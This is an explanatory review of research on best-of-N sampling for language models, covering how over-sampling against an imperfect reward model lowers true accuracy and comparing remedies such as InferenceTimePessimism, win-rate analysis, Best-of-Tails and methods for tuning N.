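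KL regularization can also require far more draws than χ² regularization, because rejection sampling needs roughly as many draws as the largest likelihood ratio. Under a χ² penalty, no answer's ratio exceeds 1 + R_max/β, while under a KL penalty it can be as high as about exp(R_max/β). With R_max = 1 and β = 0.1, that means about 11 draws for χ² and 22,000 for KL. The KL figure is a worst case, which arises when the high-scoring answers are extremely rare.

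### The experiments

Huang and colleagues compared the two algorithms on three benchmarks with checkable answers. GSM8K's test set has about 1,000 grade-school word problems. From MMLU they took the college mathematics and college chemistry questions, about 100 of each, and from MATH, a set of harder mathematics problems, 512 chosen at random. The base policies were small open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Four reward models provided the scores: OASST, the smallest at 1.4 billion parameters, then GEMMA-RM, LLAMA-RM and ARMO-RM, the largest.

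For each prompt and base policy, they generated about 20,000 answers and drew 50 random subsets of N answers for each setting. The true reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. On GSM8K with OASST as the reward model, the accuracy of best-of-N rose and then fell as N grew, while its average OASST score kept rising. With a tuned β, the accuracy of InferenceTimePessimism rose throughout, and its average OASST score levelled off.

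The main comparison fixes N at 8,192 and reports the percentage lift, which is the change in accuracy relative to the base policy's accuracy. A lift of 100% means accuracy doubled. The table gives results for the base policy Mistral-7B, except for the last column, which shows in how many of the 11 pairings of a benchmark with one of four base policies InferenceTimePessimism had the higher average.

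| Reward model | GSM8K: pessimism | GSM8K: best-of-N | MATH: pessimism | MATH: best-of-N | Pessimism ahead, all pairings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | +4.2 | −12.1 | +10.3 | −20.1 | 10 of 11 (one tie) |
| GEMMA-RM | +25.4 | +22.5 | +46.2 | +47.5 | 10 of 11 |
| LLAMA-RM | +57.3 | +58.3 | +129.6 | +133.1 | 4 of 11 |
| ARMO-RM | +53.2 | +63.7 | +91.4 | +102.1 | 4 of 11 |

Pessimism helps when the reward model is weak and tends to hurt slightly when the reward model is strong. With OASST, best-of-N at 8,192 samples often did worse than a single answer from the base policy, and InferenceTimePessimism prevented most of that harm. With ARMO-RM, best-of-N usually did better. Many of the differences are within the margin of error, but the two GSM8K differences at the top and bottom of the table (16 points in favour of pessimism and 10 points against it) are several times their standard errors.

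The algorithm's penalty for uncertainty may explain its losses with strong reward models. For one GSM8K problem, Huang and colleagues plotted the scores of right and wrong answers separately. Under ARMO-RM, every wrong answer scored below the best right one, so best-of-N with enough samples always picks a right answer. The penalty can only reduce accuracy there, and they acknowledge that their algorithm may be too conservative in such cases.

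The comparison favours InferenceTimePessimism. "Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?" reports that algorithm's result at the best β, but best-of-N had to use all 8,192 samples, even where a smaller N would have done better. The table therefore measures how much harm an excessive N does, not which algorithm is better when both are well tuned. The paper states that a properly tuned best-of-N performs about as well as InferenceTimePessimism.

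The large loss with ARMO-RM is odd given that β was tuned. As β approaches zero, the experimental version of the algorithm returns the top-scoring answer, as best-of-N does, so a full search over β should at least have matched best-of-N. The tested values of β probably did not go low enough.

Two details of the implementation also depart from the theorem. The proof assumes fresh answers for the acceptance step, but the experiments reused the N answers from which λ was estimated. This saves compute, but the guarantee no longer strictly applies. In the curves that vary N, when the algorithm accepted nothing, it returned the best-of-N choice instead of a random answer from the base policy. This is sensible because acceptance fails mostly at small N, where best-of-N is fairly safe. However, the curves therefore partly show best-of-N at small N, and for small β this fallback produced a slight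 dip in accuracy as N grew. Across a range of β values, accuracy declined less than it did for best-of-N as N grew, but avoiding the decline altogether usually required tuning.

Huang and colleagues attribute the near-tie between the tuned algorithms to the benchmarks they chose. With right-or-wrong answers, C and C∞ are equal, which suits best-of-N. They expect pessimism to have a larger advantage on tasks with finer grades of quality, such as judging whether a whole proof is correct instead of only its final answer.

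"Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?" also tested a more graded task, AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4o-mini compared each answer with one from the base policy. The judging was expensive, so this test used only 128 questions and 5 repetitions, and the results were too noisy to distinguish the algorithms. The experiments therefore support the claim that a separate β protects against an excessive N when the reward model is poor. They essentially don't test the theorem's other advantage, a better rate than any choice of N can achieve, because that advantage appears only when C∞ is much larger than C.

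## Is best-of-N suboptimal after all? Win rate and other remedies

Adam Block, a co-author of the 2025 paper, and Ved Sriraman reached a more favorable conclusion about best-of-N a year later. They prove that best-of-N with a well-tuned N is nearly optimal when performance is measured by win rate instead of expected true reward. They still find reward hacking at large N, and they propose a simpler remedy than InferenceTimePessimism. Their paper is purely theoretical, so its importance depends on whether win rate is the right measure.

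### The case for win rate

Doubling every score can greatly increase the squared error that the 2025 analysis uses, but best-of-N would still choose the same answer. Reward models also learn from comparisons that show which answer is better, but not directly by how much. Sriraman and Block question whether a numerical true reward exists when nobody observes one. For open-ended tasks such as dialogue, evaluators usually report how often a model's answers beat those of a reference model.

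They therefore measure a policy by its win rate against the base policy:

P(r*(y) > r*(y′)) + ½ · P(r*(y) = r*(y′)), with y drawn from the policy and y′ from the base policy.

The base policy scores ½ against itself, and regret becomes the comparator's win rate minus the algorithm's.

The matching measure of reward model error is the pairwise error, ε_pw, which is the average disagreement between the order of two answers under r̂ and their true order, when both answers are drawn from the base policy. The disagreement is 0 if the orders agree, 1 if they are reversed, and ½ if only one of the orders is a tie.

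A small pairwise error does not guarantee a small squared error, or vice versa. If r̂ is ten times r*, the pairwise error is zero but the squared error may be large. Conversely, if many answers are almost equally good, a little noise in r̂ changes their order. In one such example, the squared error can shrink towards zero while the pairwise error ε_pw stays at 1/16 or more.

### Why a tuned best-of-N is nearly optimal

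Theorem 3 in the paper bounds the win-rate regret of best-of-N, up to a constant factor, by

N · ε_pw · log(1/ε_pw) + E_M, where M = N / log(1/ε_pw) and

E_M = average of max(0, π*(y)/π_ref(y) − M) over answers y drawn from π_ref.

E_M is the part of the comparator's probability that a policy cannot match if it makes each answer at most M times as likely as the base policy does. This term comes from the rejection-sampling argument used in the 2025 proof. The other term arises because best-of-N makes each answer at most N times as likely, so it multiplies the average ranking error by at most N.

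Theorem 4 shows that no algorithm in the sample-and-evaluate framework can do much better than a tuned best-of-N. For any such algorithm, there are rewards with pairwise error at most ε, and a comparator, for which regret is at least a constant times the minimum of M · ε + E_M over M. A tuned best-of-N matches this bound up to a logarithmic factor. The theorem assumes that no single answer has positive probability, which is a reasonable idealization for long text but not for one-word answers.

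E_M is at most C/M, where C is the coverage coefficient. Ignoring logarithms, the best N is therefore about √(C/ε_pw), and the regret is about √(C · ε_pw). With C = 10 and ε_pw = 0.001, N is 100 and each of the two terms is about 0.1.

InferenceTimePessimism limits the harm by keeping a policy's average likelihood ratio low, which is enough when the squared error is small. When only the pairwise error is small, the harm can grow with the largest ratio, so the best protection is to cap every ratio at the same value. Best-of-N already does this, with a cap of N.

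The 2025 lower bound also relies on rare answers whose rewards differ greatly from the rest, and Sriraman and Block point out that these barely affect win rate. Suppose that good answers, with a true reward of 0.5, make up the top tenth of the base policy's output, and that a brilliant answer worth 1 turns up once in 10,000 draws. Returning a good answer instead of the brilliant one lowers expected reward by 0.5 but win rate by only 0.05, because a good answer already has a win rate of about 95%.

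The same thing happens in the three-answer example from earlier, where best-of-N with 10,000 samples almost always returns the overrated trap. Best-of-N's regret is then 0.31 in expected reward but only 0.05 in win rate. Reward hacking still increases win-rate regret, however, from a minimum of 0.002 at N = 73 to about 25 times that at N = 10,000. If the trap were truly worse than the null answer, the win rate at large N would fall almost to zero.

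### A random pick from the top 1/M

To remove this decline, Sriraman and Block draw N answers, keep the N/M with the highest scores (rounding up), and return one of those at random. With N = M this is ordinary best-of-N. As N grows, the output approaches the base policy restricted to its top 1/M of answers by score, so no answer becomes more than M times likelier. The regret is at most a constant times

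E_M + M · ε_pw + 1/N,

in which a larger N can only help. The rule needs no rejection step and no estimated threshold.

With M = 20 and a large N, this rule returns the trap 1% of the time in the three-answer example, close to the 0.84% for InferenceTimePessimism. But M is as hard to choose as β. At M = 5, about half of the answers would be null. Sriraman and Block themselves expect best-of-N to remain the usual choice when nobody needs a guarantee that holds for every large N.

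They also prove that for any factor c, there is a problem on which the χ² policy with its best β has at least c times the win-rate regret of the top-1/M policy with its best M. This is likely because χ² weights depend on the gaps between scores, while win rate depends only on the order of answers. The result concerns a ratio on specially constructed problems, so it doesn't show how often the difference matters.

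### When each measure fits

Win rate suits tasks where people can compare answers but can't grade them, such as creative writing. Expected reward is better when the size of a mistake matters. Win rate counts a medical answer that is slightly worse than the reference the same as a dangerous one, as one loss.

For right-or-wrong answers, the two measures rank policies identically, and both papers find that a tuned best-of-N is close to optimal. However, the pairwise error ε_pw is at least ¼ for such answers, even if every right answer outscores every wrong one. This is because at least half of all pairs are true ties (both right or both wrong), a real-valued score almost never ties, and each true tie that the score breaks counts as half an error. The bound therefore guarantees nothing for N ≥ 4.

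Another limitation is that benchmarks often compare answers with those of a strong outside model instead of the base policy. The theory extends to this case, but the error term grows by a factor of L, the largest ratio of the outside model's probability for an answer to the base policy's. L could be enormous for long answers from a much stronger model.

The two papers do not formally contradict each other, because they assume different things about the reward model and measure different kinds of regret. Sriraman and Block suggest that the suboptimality found in 2025 is "an artifact of the assumptions". That goes too far for expected reward, where the 2025 lower bound still holds. Sriraman and Block also prove that a small pairwise error cannot guarantee low regret in expected reward.

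### Making the caution more selective

InferenceTimePessimism did well with weak reward models but often did worse than best-of-N with strong ones. Two later methods are designed to avoid this problem by applying caution only where it seems necessary.

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, set the degree of caution separately for each prompt. They use the Tsallis divergence, a family of penalties with a parameter α that gives the KL penalty as α approaches 1 and the χ² penalty at α = 2. After scaling scores to lie between 0 and 1, they give each answer the weight

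[1 + (α − 1) · r̂/λ]^(1/(α−1)),

where λ is a fixed strength, and draw one of the N answers with probability proportional to its weight. With λ = 0.1, an answer that scores 1 gets 148 times the weight of one that scores 0.5 as α approaches 1. It gets 2.9 times the weight at α = 1.5 and 1.8 times at α = 2.

The method chooses α by using the highest √N scores to estimate how densely answers cluster near the maximum. Hsu and colleagues call a dense cluster there a heavy tail, and they select more cautiously in that case because strong selection would raise the score little and risk picking overrated answers. If high scores are rare, they select more aggressively so as not to miss them.

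They tested Best-of-Tails with three base models, the same four reward models as in the 2025 experiments, and up to 1,024 samples on GSM8K, MMLU and MATH. They also tested it on AlpacaFarm, a set of open-ended instructions, using another reward model as a proxy for true quality. Best-of-Tails reached higher peak performance than InferenceTimePessimism and avoided best-of-N's decline at large sample counts. It needs no true-reward labels to run, though its settings need validation, and its estimate of the tail is noisy with fewer than about 50 samples.

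The comparison may be unfair to InferenceTimePessimism. Hsu and colleagues' formula for it makes an answer's weight proportional to its score and omits the threshold below which the weight is zero. An answer that scores 1 then gets only twice the weight of one that scores 0.5, whatever the setting. If they ran this version, that alone would have made it level off early.

The premise also has a problem, because you can't tell from the distribution of scores which high-scoring answers are good. Yano and colleagues point out that a heavy tail is harmless if correct answers dominate it.

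Block's other follow-up, *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026), looks at the content of each answer. It trains a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of typical answers from the base policy. The network predicts poorly on answers unlike those it trained on, so its squared error measures how unfamiliar an answer is. The method subtracts a multiple of this error from each answer's score and returns the answer with the highest result. Training needs prompts and sampled answers but no true-reward labels, though choosing the size of the penalty may still require some.

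Their tests used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and OASST, the weakest reward model in the 2025 experiments. They trained the predictor only on GSM8K. The table gives the highest accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512, in percent.

| Benchmark | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, 71.5 | 82.6, 81.1 | 81.3, 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5, 8.5 | 12.3, 10.1 | 13.6, 11.9 |
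| BigBench-Hard | 17.3, 1.7 | 18.5, 11.0 | 22.9, 22.1 |

The penalty beat the best result of ordinary best-of-N, so it did more than prevent a collapse. But on the two harder benchmarks, ignoring the reward model worked even better, so these results show how bad OASST is there more than they show how to combine the two signals. Part of the gain may also come from formatting. In one example, the penalty moved a long wrong answer that ignored the required format from first place to 996th of 1,000. The main comparison also leaves out InferenceTimePessimism and stronger reward models, and extra caution is more likely to hurt when the reward model is stronger.

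Larger predictors matched the reward model's representations more closely but gave lower accuracy, apparently because they also predicted unfamiliar answers well. Training predictors to match a random network's output instead removed most of the benefit.

Best-of-Majority, a method from October 2025, guards more directly against answers that are rare among the N samples. It discards them and selects from the rest by score. The method works only where answers can repeat, as final answers to mathematics problems do.

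### Keeping best-of-N and choosing its strength

If a tuned best-of-N is good enough, one still has to tune it, either by choosing N or by fixing N and softening the selection. Soft best-of-N does the latter by returning each of the N answers with probability proportional to exp(λ · r̂), so the choice is nearly random when λ is small and approaches ordinary best-of-N as λ grows. Aminian and colleagues find in theory and experiments that this smoothing reduces overoptimization, especially when the reward model is poor.

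HedgeTune, from Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, finds the best value of either N or λ. It takes a set of answers with both reward model scores and true rewards, and converts each score to a percentile u between 0 and 1. If r*(u) is the average true reward at percentile u, best-of-N has the expected true reward

V(N) = ∫ r*(u) · N · u^(N−1) du.

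HedgeTune then solves for the N where the derivative of V is zero. This calibration happens once, but it needs a true reward for every answer in the set. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting these rewards from a stronger reward model or a language model judge.

They justify the search with a theorem that V has at most one peak or trough, but they state it for any bounded true reward, which is too broad. Suppose that answers are wrong below the 90th percentile, right from there to the 99.9th, wrong from there to the 99.999th, and right above that. Best-of-N is then right about 95% of the time at N = 50, 6% at N = 5,000 and 99% at N = 500,000. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) gives the corrected statement that V has no more turning points than r*(u). Checking the whole estimated curve is therefore safer than relying on a single solution.

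In a synthetic test, Khalaf and colleagues sampled 60,000 answers to one prompt and made the scores misleading for the top 5%. From about N = 50, soft best-of-N with the best λ gave roughly 10% more true reward than best-of-N. They also trained small reward models on labels from a larger one. The evaluation used 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. Tuning recovered the peak true reward when reward hacking occurred, but when the small model always disagreed with the larger one, it was best not to select at all.

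Labelling every answer is expensive. *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates V(N) with only one true reward per prompt, plus unlabelled samples to establish where the labelled answer ranks. The estimate is an average of the true rewards, each weighted by about N · u^(N−1), as in the formula for V(N). For N = 100, an answer at the 99th percentile gets a weight of 37, while one at the median gets almost none. A reward predictor can make the estimate more precise, and the labelled answers correct the predictor's mistakes.

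A developer could choose the N with the highest estimate. A safer rule is to compute a lower confidence bound on each N's improvement over a single sample, pick the N with the highest bound, and use N = 1 if no bound is positive. With enough data and 95% confidence bounds, for example, there is at least a 95% chance that this rule does no worse than a single sample on average across prompts.

In synthetic tests with an inaccurate reward predictor, the estimator's 95% intervals contained the true value about 94% to 95% of the time. But they were nearly nine times wider at N = 256 than at N = 8, because few labelled answers rank high enough to inform estimates for a large N. On GSM8K, Schweisthal and colleagues used three base models and two reward models. They examined harmful choices in one pairing, a Qwen model with OASST. Both rules did less harm there than always using 256 samples, and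 the safer rule did the least.

Yano and colleagues try to decide when to stop sampling without using labels. Their rule fits two overlapping Gaussian distributions to a prompt's scores, treats the one with the higher mean as the correct answers, and stops near the point where the highest score should start to come from the other distribution. They tested it on 2,878 problem-model pairs. With a reward model that was especially prone to hacking, the rule improved accuracy on the affected problems and used fewer samples. It did not improve accuracy on problems where more sampling helped, and it can fail if wrong answers have the higher average score.

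Gui and colleagues first check whether N needs a limit. They subtract the average true reward of all answers from that of the highest-scoring answers, and treat a negative difference as a warning. They use half of the labelled data to compute this difference and choose a limit on N, and the other half to test whether the limit helps.

They applied this to 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 labelled answers per prompt. Only six of the 65 model-task pairings had a negative difference, all on MBPP+, a set of short programming problems. Just one of the six had a clear rise and fall in accuracy, which peaked at N = 2 and dropped 5.9 percentage points by N = 32. In three others, selection lowered accuracy from the start, by 7.6 to 17.1 points. Limiting N and using soft best-of-N each gained an average of 9.2 points across the six pairings.

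The warning predicted where a limit would help, with an AUC of 0.983, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The reward model's ordinary accuracy at ranking right answers above wrong ones had an AUC of 0.972, a difference within the margin of error. A measure of how the top scores spread out, which uses no labels, had an AUC of only 0.355. Best-of-Tails uses a different estimate, but this result adds to the doubt that scores alone can show when to be cautious.

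These tests stop at 32 samples, so they can't rule out a decline at larger N. In a separate test on MATH-500 with up to 256 samples, one reward model misordered 19% of the pairs of right and wrong answers, yet best-of-N was most accurate at N = 256.
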